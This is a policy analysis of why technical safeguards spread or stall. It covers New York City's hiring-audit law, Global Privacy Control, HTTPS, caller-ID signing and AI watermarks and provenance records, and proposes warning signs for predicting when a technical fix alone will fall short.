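DCWP became much more active in 2026, but there is little sign that this activity extended to Local Law 144. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency. Its first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

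Attention to AI came later. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an October report in a newspaper for city workers, describes a speech in which Levine emphasised enforcing existing city laws. By November, DCWP had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early concerns and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

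DCWP does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144 by early December. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could supply some of the missing facts about who uses these tools, but it doesn't require any employer to publish an audit.

DCWP was able to punish other wrongs against job seekers. It reported that CMP Employment Agency, which had charged people illegal advance fees, was ordered to pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution. People who pay an illegal fee know they paid it and can prove it with a receipt. An applicant whom a program ranks 400th out of 1,000 gets the same rejection as everyone else who is turned down, and can't tell from it how the program ranked them.

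### Vague scope, invisible tools or too little expertise?

Lack of expertise explains the least about why there were so few audits. It probably explains why DCWP missed most of the problems in the audits it read, although it had experts close at hand and did not ask them. Better reviewers would have led the 32 companies to produce better audits, but would not have led any other company to produce one.

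The reliance on complaints matters more. Even if 311 had routed every call correctly, few people would have had anything to report, because an applicant would need to know that the employer used a tool, how heavily the employer relied on it and that no audit existed. The contrast with CMP supports this explanation, but a ban on advance fees is also a much simpler rule to apply, which may explain part of the difference.

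The law's vague scope was probably the main reason there were so few audits. It let employers lawfully avoid them, and 23 of the 26 that answered Wright and colleagues said they were outside the law. An agency can still check a claimed exemption by asking the employer how it uses the program. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could have resolved many of the unknown cases, and the vague scope and passive enforcement together explain most of the failure.

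A fairly small change to the law would also help. The city could require every large employer to file a yearly statement of whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Employers could still lie, but an inspector would have a statement to check instead of an empty web page. Wright and colleagues note that the city does not even keep a central collection of the audits employers publish.

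Better auditing software would do little to increase the number of audits. A free and perfect audit would save employers money and might persuade some that are putting it off. But it would also make a ratio of 0.70 harder to dismiss as a measurement error, which gives an employer with a biased tool more reason to claim an exemption. Still, one obstacle is partly technical, because most employers rent their tools and the vendor holds the training data and inner workings that a thorough auditor would need. The city placed the duty on employers because it has authority over them and not over software companies elsewhere.

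### Broader laws and later dates

Other governments have written stronger duties, but several have delayed them. Illinois has gone further than New York in one respect, because since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment as well as requiring notice, according to National Law Review (2026). An employer with a biased tool therefore cannot comply just by disclosing its use.

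Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law. The new law starts in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices and on explanations to people who receive an unfavourable decision, which would at least give rejected applicants a basis for a complaint.

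The EU's AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk. Providers will have to manage the risks and examine their data for bias, and deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, while keeping the duty described in section 4 to mark AI output. The Act also lets some providers decide that their system is not high-risk, but unlike employers in New York, they have to write down their reasons and show them to a regulator who asks.

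## What made similar technical fixes succeed or fail on the internet?

Older internet safeguards spread when they were cheap and somebody could easily penalise those who didn't adopt them. They struggled when the companies that needed to adopt them made money by not doing so. Legal duties had mixed results. Web encryption became almost universal without a general law requiring it, while unwanted calls continued after US law made phone companies digitally sign calls. A privacy signal backed by California law did better than a nearly identical voluntary one, but many websites still ignore it.

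### Who bears the loss

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

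Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails. Four countries are too few to prove this, and their banks surely differed in other ways. But the spending figures count against the most obvious alternative explanation, that the European banks had invested too little.

When the people who control a system don't bear the losses it causes, their choices create an externality, a cost or benefit to outsiders. In an example Anderson took from the economist Hal Varian, people might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 for software to stop attackers from using those computers to flood Amazon with traffic. Amazon would benefit from this software but cannot install it on other people's machines. Varian proposed making network operators pay for the damage when the flood came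 from their customers' computers. The operators could then press their customers to install the software, or supply it themselves.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Credit cards took almost two decades to catch on because few shops accepted them and few customers carried them, so neither group had much reason to start. Once enough of both had joined, the cards spread quickly. A safeguard that depends on other people's participation can stall early for the same reason, even if everyone would eventually gain from it.

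### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) are almost the same technology. Whenever a browser requests a page, it sends the website a few lines of information, such as the user's preferred language. A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds the line "DNT: 1", and one with GPC adds "Sec-GPC: 1". The website has to read the line and change what it does with the visitor's data, because neither line blocks anything itself.

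Websites that sell advertising can lose money by honouring a reader's privacy signal. Suppose advertisers pay a news site $4 per thousand views for ads matched to each reader's interests and $2 for other ads. If readers who switch on the signal account for 10 million views a year, honouring it costs the site $20,000 a year. Those readers gain some privacy, but the site benefits only if they visit more often as a result.

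Browsers began to offer Do Not Track around 2011. No US law made websites obey it, although California required them from 2014 to disclose how they responded. Most websites ignored Do Not Track, and the group writing a technical standard for it closed in 2019 because too few companies had adopted it.

Global Privacy Control (GPC), introduced in 2020, had legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents forbid businesses to sell or share their personal information, and businesses must treat a GPC signal as such a request. Like the EU's duty to mark AI output, this requirement gave companies a reason to act on a signal that would otherwise only cost them money. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, partly over ignoring GPC. Disney later paid $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under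 the act, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.

Compliance is still patchy. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* describes a crawl of 11,708 sites that checked for four standard places where a site can record a visitor's opt-out. Only about a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data used any of the four. Of the 3,226 that did in December 2023, 44 percent recorded the opt-out everywhere they should have, and the share was 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent in April. The method could not measure compliance at the other two thirds, so the rate for the whole group could be higher or lower.

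In tests by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, the share of sites that failed to honour GPC fell slowly, from 75 percent in 2023 to 69 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. Consumer Reports' *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws* gives a lower failure rate for a narrower test. Working with researchers from Wesleyan University, the consumer group found that 12 of 40 online retailers appeared to target shoppers with ads on other websites despite the signal. A retailer could pass this test and still share data in ways that ads would not reveal.

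Lack of public demand does not explain these figures. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 94 percent of participants said they would turn GPC on, and 81 percent correctly understood what it does. Technical faults explain some of the failures. *Most Companies Don't Honor Privacy Opt-Outs* (Dinzeo, 2024) quotes the view that companies want to comply but their systems are broken. This is plausible, because a commercial website may contain code from many advertising companies, and the opt-out has to reach all of them. But a company has less incentive to find and repair a broken opt-out quickly than a broken checkout page, because the checkout fault loses sales immediately while the opt-out fault brings in advertising money until a regulator notices.

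GPC has almost certainly changed more behaviour than Do Not Track did, but the comparison is not a clean test of the law, for several reasons:

- GPC came about a decade later, when many companies had already built systems for handling opt-outs under European and Californian law.
- It asks for less. Under California law, it tells a business not to sell or share a visitor's data, but the business can still record for its own purposes what the visitor reads. Do Not Track asked sites not to "track" people, and the companies and privacy groups involved never agreed on what that covered.
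- Microsoft announced in 2012 that its browser would send Do Not Track by default. This let advertisers argue that the signal did not express the user's own choice.
- These studies measured compliance with GPC only, so they cannot show how much better it does.

A better test would be to send GPC signals to the same websites from states with and without a legal duty to honour them. DataGrail tested only in states with such a duty. If sites obeyed the signal in California but ignored it in states without the duty, the technology or the date would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

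### How encryption spread across the web

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Without encryption, anyone who controls a café's wifi can read what a customer types into a page or insert malicious code into it. With HTTPS, the website first sends the browser a certificate like the ones in section 3, here tied to the site's web address. The browser checks that it trusts the certificate authority, then agrees on secret keys with the website and encrypts everything that follows.

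Website owners have to obtain and keep renewing the certificate needed to encrypt their site's traffic. Before 2015, this was mostly done by hand, and it was complicated and often expensive, according to a conference talk by Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate authority. Many owners also doubted that they needed encryption. The owner of a gardening blog, for example, paid for the certificate, but it mainly benefited readers on unsafe networks.

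Let's Encrypt removed most of the cost by issuing certificates free and automatically. It issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015 and its billionth in 2020. Firefox's maker Mozilla, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the companies Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust paid to start it. IdenTrust, which was already a trusted certificate authority, also vouched for Let's Encrypt so that existing browsers would accept its certificates. In its account of its first ten years, Let's Encrypt credits Squarespace and Shopify, which run websites for other people, with much of the growth that took it to a million certificates a day in 2018. Their customers no longer had to decide anything, which is the advantage Weinberg claimed for technical fixes (section 1).

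Meanwhile, browser makers discouraged sites from staying unencrypted. In 2016, Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* described Google's plan for Chrome to warn people about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card details, and eventually about all unencrypted pages. The first warnings appeared in January 2017, and from July 2018 Chrome marked every unencrypted (HTTP) page "Not secure".

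The adoption figures below come from Google (2016), Let's Encrypt's anniversary account, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), a post by Chrome's security team.

| Date | What the figure covers | Share of page loads using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chrome | about 30–45% |
| November 2016 | Chrome on desktop computers | more than 50% |
| Around 2020 | Chrome | about 95–99% |
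| 2025 | Chrome, public websites only | nearly 97% on Linux, over 99% on Android and Mac |
| 2025 | Firefox, worldwide | about 80% |

The size of the rise depends on the measure. Let's Encrypt has given its own starting point as both "below 30%" and 39 percent. It suspects, but does not know, that much of the remaining unencrypted traffic comes from organisations' internal sites. Counting page loads gives most weight to the busiest websites, so these figures are a poor guide to small ones.

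No one can separate the effects of free certificates and browser warnings, because the two overlapped. More than half of Chrome's desktop page loads used HTTPS before the first warning appeared, so the warnings cannot have caused all of the rise in HTTPS use, although site owners may have acted because they knew warnings were coming. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause either. Its executive director writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) that it can't claim all the credit, and Threatpost's *Half of Chrome Pageloads Are HTTPS* mentions that Cloudflare, Amazon and WordPress also offered free certificates. Google had also announced in 2014 that it would rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results.

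Cheap certificates made strict warnings practical. Suppose a person opens 200 pages a day. If 39 percent of page loads used HTTPS, a browser that warned about every unencrypted page would interrupt the person 122 times a day, and they would soon turn off the warnings or change browsers. At 98 percent, it would interrupt them four times a day. Google waited until October 2026 to make Chrome ask permission by default before opening an unencrypted public site. Chrome does not ask again about sites the person visits regularly. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early data showing that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week.

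The permission prompt also fixed a weakness of the old label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, add that many people overlooked the label, and that it never appeared when an unencrypted address immediately redirected to an encrypted one. Those redirects are one problem that free tools had left unsolved. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of the organisations responsible, switching to HTTPS was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention", and a warning shown to their visitors gives them a reason to attend to it.

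Chrome is a chokepoint because so much traffic has to pass through it that Google can set conditions for everyone else. For example, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys from March 15, 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 3, 2026). Anyone who then opens a site that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google can enforce this deadline without a law because websites cannot do without Chrome's users.

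### Why signed calls can still be fraudulent

Caller-ID signing is meant to stop "spoofing", in which a caller makes somebody else's number appear on the recipient's phone. The US system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. When a bank phones a customer, it works like this:

1. The bank's phone company writes a short record containing the number, the company's own name and a grade for how much it knows about the caller.
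2. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it along with the call.
3. The customer's phone company checks the signature, and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The grades, known as attestations, have these meanings:

- **A:** the phone company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but has not verified the right to use the number.
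- **C:** it cannot vouch for the caller, often because the call came from abroad.

As with C2PA's records for pictures, a valid signature does not make the statement true.

Congress passed the TRACED Act against robocalls in 2019. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, ordered them to use STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021. More than four years after that deadline, most calls still arrived unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, based on data from companies that use its software, shows that about 42 percent of calls were signed, with 30.1 percent at attestation level A, 3.3 percent at B and 8.3 percent at C.

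The main gap in coverage comes from older equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call between two modern phone companies can lose its signature if it crosses a single older link. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that 85 percent of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent between smaller ones, which have been slower to replace old equipment. Upgrading involves an externality, because a small carrier pays the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks who receive its customers' calls. It also involves a network effect, because the carrier's signatures do little good if the next carrier on the route cannot pass them on.

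Signed calls can be fraudulent because phone companies often give the wrong grade. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers and gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice with AI. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules the FCC proposed in May, presents broader evidence, including an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B, even though the system was supposed to expose them.

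A call can be fraudulent even when its A rating is correct. A fraudster can obtain a real number and call from it under a plausible business name, and the call will correctly receive an A because the caller is allowed to use the number. In December 2025, the FCC said that robocallers were getting around its protections through internet phone companies with access to real numbers.

An A may therefore be of very little use to the recipient in judging a call. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, estimates that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A, according to the FCC's proposal. If about 30 percent of all calls do, as in TransNexus's data, an A is more common on illegal calls than on calls in general. The comparison is rough because the two companies counted different calls. If Numeracle left out unsigned calls, its figure should instead be compared with the 72 percent of signed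 calls that carry an A, and an A would then be some evidence that a call is legal.

Numeracle blames incentives, because the phone companies that grade calls are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A phone company that signs a call earns money from the caller, while the person who might be defrauded is often another company's customer. In 2001, Anderson criticised a similar arrangement in which software vendors had begun to choose and pay the laboratories that evaluated their products' security, so they could shop around for the easiest one.

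The FCC's proposal names two leading causes, vague standards for assigning grades and dishonest phone companies, and the evidence suggests that both matter. TNS found that some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, which is more likely to be carelessness or confusion than fraud. For other carriers, the figure was 57 percent.

Most problem robocalls seem to come from a few carriers. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, attributed 90 percent of the problem calls it examined to 45 carriers, while the FCC's robocall database lists nearly 11,000 phone companies. Other companies could refuse calls from these carriers, but the FCC cites complaints that carriers kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco after investigators repeatedly traced such calls to it. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), can also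 take away a company's permission to sign calls. Its report for 2025 (STI-GA, 2026) describes removing many companies and admitting others, largely in response to FCC orders.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to investigate the companies whose calls they carry, setting firmer rules for grades, and banning carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based connections. The ban would come closest to what Chrome does, because carriers would refuse calls from a company that did not sign them.

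The system makes illegal calls easier to trace, and in 2022 the FCC found that it worked as designed when phone companies applied it properly. The In Compliance Magazine article *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes the 906,622 robocall complaints that the agency received from 2020 to 2024 as a significant decrease. But complaints are a weak measure, because people may also have stopped complaining or answering unknown numbers. In 2025 the FCC still estimated that robocalls disrupted Americans' lives more than a dozen times a month on average, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the law.

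### Law, costs and chokepoints

These safeguards differed in what they cost the companies that had to act, whether acting alone was useful, and who could penalise a refusal:

| Safeguard | Does acting cost the company income? | Is it useful if one company acts alone? | Who can penalise a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Yes, from advertising | Yes | Nobody |
| GPC | Yes, from advertising | Yes | State regulators, case by case |
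| HTTPS | Rarely | Yes | Browser makers, automatically |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Yes, for companies that profit from robocalls | Only if the rest of the route supports it | The FCC and STI-GA, case by case |

HTTPS spread without a general legal duty to adopt it, while STIR/SHAKEN shows that a legal duty may not be enough. The table suggests that this is partly because a browser checks every connection and applies the penalty immediately, whereas a regulator has to find a violation, prove it and pursue the company. Encryption also had few committed opponents. By section 1's perfect-tool standard, much of the obstacle to HTTPS was technical, because most website owners had no reason to refuse a free, effortless certificate. The success of HTTPS is therefore weak evidence that a chokepoint could overcome resistance from companies that profit from refusing a safeguard.

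A chokepoint also helps only if whoever controls it wants to use it. Google gains from a safer web and loses little by warning people about unencrypted sites. It has less reason to enforce Global Privacy Control (GPC) than HTTPS, because it earns most of its money from advertising. webXray, a company that audits websites for privacy violations, reported in 2026 that cookie banners certified by Google did not stop Google from setting cookies after people had opted out through GPC. webXray sells its tool to lawyers who look for such violations, so it has an interest in finding them.

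Three cases are too few to separate the effects of law, cost and control from those of other differences between them. For example, phone networks contain decades-old equipment, while browsers update automatically. Robocallers also look for ways around call signing, whereas website owners who neglect encryption are not trying to defeat it.

HTTPS also looks more successful than call signing partly because people judge it by a less demanding measure. A criminal can get a free certificate for a fake bank website as easily as a bank can for a real one, so encryption, like a signature on a call, does not prove that the other party is honest. Neither safeguard has solved the problem of fraud. Adoption is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still wide. At least 95 percent of Chrome's page loads used HTTPS about five years after Let's Encrypt began, but only about 42 percent of calls in TransNexus's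 data carried a signature four and a half years after the FCC's deadline.

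## What early signs show that a technical solution alone will not be enough?

The most useful early warning is that a tool depends on people who gain little from using it, and outsiders couldn't tell if they didn't use it. This combines two of six signs that recur in the cases above. Most of the six signs were visible when researchers first proposed the tools. But nobody has tested whether the signs predict failure, and some were also present for HTTPS, which succeeded.

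### Vaccines and reading lessons

Weinberg left open how to tell in advance which social problems technology can fix. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University took up that question in *Nature* in 2008 by comparing two important and heavily researched problems, preventing disease and teaching children to read. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they found that vaccines had brought great progress even in a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health care system. No method of teaching reading had dominated for long, and they found no compelling evidence that the teaching had become more effective in a century.

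Sarewitz and Nelson drew three rules from the contrast, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces:

- The technology must "largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine protects a child whether or not the clinic is well run, whereas a reading method works only through a particular teacher and class.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, notes that measles killed more than 2.6 million people in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017. No reading method has a result that plain.
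- Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from folk wisdom and trial and error more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since. Reading lessons have no such core.

Sarewitz and Nelson still thought research was worth doing on problems that don't meet the rules, but they wanted its sponsors to present it as exploration that might pay off in the long term and might well fail.

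The rules give mixed results for the four main cases:

| | Link from cause to effect | Agreed criteria | Technical core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermarks | Partial: the text carries a mark, but a reader needs a detector | Mostly: detection rate at a fixed false positive rate | Yes: keyed word choice |
| Provenance records | Weak: other companies must keep and show the record | Mostly, except for lightly edited photos | Yes: hashes, signatures and certificates |
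| Model cards | Weak: the developer must be candid and the reader must act | Weak: anyone can count cards, but not what they omit | Hardly: a template |
| Debiasing and bias audits | Strong for face analysis, weak for bail | Weak where groups' base rates differ | Yes: adjusting thresholds |

The rules fit model cards and the COMPAS dispute well. They fit text watermarks less well, because watermarks had a clear measure of success and a core method that researchers kept improving, yet OpenAI left them unused for years. A defender could reply that watermarks fail the rule about cause and effect, since the harm is that people are deceived, and a mark nobody can read doesn't prevent that. That is fair, but it makes the result depend on how someone words the problem.

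A formal version of the rules shows how much depends on their wording. In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz have experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each of three rules. Their formula for a cautious decision-maker converts each rating *p* to 3*p*² − 2*p*³, multiplies the three results and takes the cube root. A zero on any rule therefore makes the total zero. Using 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high, they scored nineteenth-century hand-made dyes at 0.18 and the synthetic dyes that replaced them at 0.90.

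Suppose text watermarks rate 0.8 for agreed criteria and 0.8 for their technical core. If the problem is to identify ChatGPT's text, 0.5 seems fair for cause and effect, and the score is

(0.5 × 0.896 × 0.896)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.74.

If the problem is that AI text deceives people, 0.2 is more realistic, and the score falls to 0.44. That is below the 0.5 threshold used in the dye example, so whether the watermark passes depends on which of the two descriptions of the problem is used.

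Almudi and colleagues conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for instance, invented the battery without a supporting theory or a standard core to build on. Almudi and colleagues recommend a more modest use of the rules, to screen out unpromising directions.

A larger gap is that none of the rules covers who has to use the technology and what they would gain. Sarewitz argued that technologies meeting the rules are better at overcoming political and organisational obstacles. This is plausible for vaccines, because parents, doctors, schools and manufacturers all benefit from them, but OpenAI expected to lose customers if it introduced a good watermark.

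The rules also have a doubtful forecasting record. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become far cheaper and spread around the world, while air capture is still done on a tiny scale. Governments subsidised solar power much more heavily, so the comparison is not a clean test of the rules, but it gives little reason to rely on them.

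### Two thought experiments

Under Section 1's perfect-tool standard, the harm that better engineering cannot prevent is whatever would remain if a tool worked flawlessly and cost nothing. It also helps to identify the harm that wider adoption cannot prevent, by asking how much would remain if everyone used today's tool, faults included, as its designers intended (the universal-use question).

| | Everyone uses today's tool: little harm remains | Everyone uses today's tool: much harm remains |
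|---|---|---|
| **Perfect and free tool: little harm remains** | HTTPS in 2014 | Face analysis before the 2018 audit |
| **Perfect and free tool: much harm remains** | Labels on AI pictures; model cards | Text watermarks; debiasing and bias audits |

HTTPS already worked in 2014, and most website owners would have accepted a free certificate that took no effort to install. Face analysis, by contrast, needed better engineering, because giving everyone a system that misclassified a third of darker-skinned women would only have spread the errors.

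Companies mainly need different incentives to label AI pictures and fill in model cards. If every image generator wrote a provenance record and every platform kept and displayed it, most ordinary AI pictures would reach viewers with a label. If every developer filled in the 2018 model card template honestly, buyers would know which groups a model served badly. Making the record more secure or the template quicker to complete would achieve neither result while companies could still skip them.

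Text watermarks need both better technique and a reason to use them. Even if every chatbot marked its text, replacing a quarter of the words would hide most of the marked text from a detector like OpenAI's. Neither better debiasing tools nor wider use of them would settle the central disagreement, because each side would use the tools to improve results on its own measure. Bias audits have the same limit, because an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep hiring the same way.

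Where a technique belongs in the table depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. If a teacher worries only about students who paste in ChatGPT's answer unedited, universal use of today's watermarks would solve most of the problem, so text watermarks move one cell to the left. If a court wants proof that a photograph is genuine, the security faults in provenance records matter much more, so those records move to the right. A researcher should therefore write down the harm before using the table.

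### Six signs and the questions they suggest

The thought experiments take some imagination, especially for a tool nobody has built yet. The signs below are more specific, and each gives researchers a question they could ask when proposing a tool.

| Sign | Clearest case | Question for a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The party that must act does not gain | Text watermarks | Who has to switch it on, and what would they lose by doing so? |
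| The benefit depends on others acting too | Provenance records | What would the public get if only one company adopted it? |
| Outsiders cannot tell whether it was done | Model cards | Could a stranger detect an omission without the company's help? |
| People dispute the measure of success | Debiasing | Would both sides accept the same number as proof that it worked? |
| Better test results do not increase use | Text watermarks | When the last version improved, who started using it? |
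| Nobody has a duty to act on the output | Bias audits | When the tool finds a problem, who must do what, and by when? |

This list draws on the cases in sections 2 to 7, and other cases might have produced a different one. Researchers can use some of its items earlier than others. The question about better test results only works in a field that already has some tools, because a new tool has no record of improvements. That question would have been useful by 2025, when Google's text watermark had been public for a year and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced one of its own.

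A solution that depends on other people may still succeed, as credit cards and telephones did, so this dependence is only a weak sign of trouble. The sign is stronger when the parties have different interests, as when an image generator relies on a social network to display the record of an image's origin and the network gains little by doing so.

It is easy to overlook that nobody has a duty to act on a problem a tool reports, because reporting it feels like progress. Uber's camera filmed the operator looking down, and New York's audits can reveal that a program selects 70 women for every 100 men, but nobody was required to change anything in response to the footage or the audit results.

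### What the inventors knew

Several inventors described these weaknesses themselves, often in the document that introduced the tool. At Aaronson's lecture in November 2022, a student jokingly asked for the watermark to wait until May 2026, "until after I graduate". OpenAI announced the watermark's release five months after that date. Another questioner asked what reason competing companies could have to build safer AI. Aaronson said one could worry that much of it would "go out the window" once it "seriously hurts the bottom lines" of the big companies, but he also hoped a cheap watermark might become standard.

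The checking problem came up a few months later on AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, imagined police asking OpenAI whether its model had written a letter that helped terrorists. He asked how the police would know, if only OpenAI held the key, that it had run the detector before answering no. Aaronson agreed that this called for a scheme anyone could check, which he did not know how to build.

In media provenance, the warnings predate C2PA. *AMP* (2020), a design for proving which publisher a media file came from, predicted that most online media would lack provenance records for years and that this gap would be the biggest obstacle to adoption. It added that software should start reporting missing records only once most media had them. In July 2026, IPTC's crawler found C2PA records on about one in 450 website pictures.

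In *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, the white paper that Adobe's provenance project published in August 2020, Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues wrote that solving the problem would also take detection and education. They put the governance of the list of trusted signers outside their scope. WITNESS, the human rights organisation mentioned in section 4, had helped to write the paper. On the same day, WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) called independent auditing of the tools a critical element that was "so far missing". The first comprehensive independent security analysis came out in April 2026. When C2PA (2022) released its first specification, it described the system as "opt-in", so no company had to use it.

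Mitchell and colleagues had the most balanced view of incentives. They warned that a model card depends on its writer's honesty, but they also expected some developers to publish details because these help customers choose a model. That expectation was roughly right for companies that sell to other businesses, but much less so for other companies.

Researchers also knew early about the conflict between fairness measures, because the proofs came out at about the same time as Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates. Readers could see the missing duty in the text of New York's audit law, which set no passing score.

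Early critics sometimes worried about the wrong thing, though. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) drew on 21 interviews to set out 14 dilemmas that tools for authenticating pictures might create, and warned that what looked like "a quick, technical fix" could cause other problems. But it predicted that social media platforms would probably introduce their own authentication measures, under pressure from regulators and to keep users engaged. Its main concern was that authentication records would become so common that people would disbelieve anyone who could not supply one, such as an activist with an old phone.

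Seven years later, the main problem is that most records never reach viewers. WITNESS may still turn out to be right, since laws now push companies to mark more content, and platforms did introduce some labels. But the report shows that careful people can identify real weaknesses in a proposal and still misjudge which one will stop it.

### Would the signs have condemned HTTPS?

Warning signs are useful only if successful tools show fewer of them than unsuccessful ones. The table below rates each case as someone might reasonably have rated it at the start. It rates HTTPS as it stood in 2014, before free certificates and browser warnings.

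| Sign | Text watermarks | Provenance records | Model cards | Bias audits | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain for the party that must act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Depends on others | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outsiders cannot tell | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disputed measure | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Better results, no more use | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early | Yes |
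| No duty to act on the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HTTPS showed two clear signs, as many as model cards did. Encryption had worked well for years, but fewer than half of page loads used it, and no general law required it. Anyone who rejected proposals because they showed one or two signs would have been wrong to reject HTTPS.

The sign about test results was misleading here because the obstacle was the cost and trouble of getting a certificate, which stronger encryption would not have reduced. So the question should cover tools that become cheaper or easier, as well as better. A researcher should not conclude that an obstacle is institutional until somebody has tried lowering the cost.

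The most important difference is probably that any browser can immediately detect whether a website uses encryption. Google could therefore add the missing penalty by having Chrome warn users about unencrypted sites. Nobody could build an equivalent warning for model cards, because a reader's software can't detect a test result that the developer deleted.

The most serious sign is that outsiders cannot check, because without outside checks even a strict law may achieve little, as in New York. Where outsiders can check, a regulator, a customer or a browser maker can add a duty or a penalty later. But outside checking is not enough by itself. Journalists repeatedly showed that platforms were failing to label AI pictures, and months later Instagram was still missing most of them.

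Two other successes fit the list better than HTTPS does. In both, few of the signs were present, and better technique accounted for most of the improvement. The face analysis companies could fix their errors alone, had a commercial reason to do so, and did not dispute the measure used in an outside audit of their products. The manufacturer of the hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs could also act alone, and the correction made its product better.

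The hospital program also shows what the list can miss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program's developers were already concerned about bias. They did not realise that using medical costs as a measure of medical need would hide it. Asking who gains and who checks would not have revealed that mistake, but someone who knew how American patients get treatment might have noticed it.

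### Hindsight and missing comparisons

It is easy to find a sentence in an old paper that predicted a problem after the problem has occurred. Most technical papers list several limitations, and readers remember the one that came true. In 2022, for example, Aaronson also worried that people would paraphrase watermarked text with another model. If OpenAI had released the watermark in 2023 and everyone had then evaded it, that remark would now look like the important warning.

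Studies of accidents have the same difficulty. Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters such as Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, people knew about the hazards beforehand, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Challenger supports this well, since some engineers and managers knew about the faulty seal. But investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster and rarely count similar warnings before flights that landed safely.

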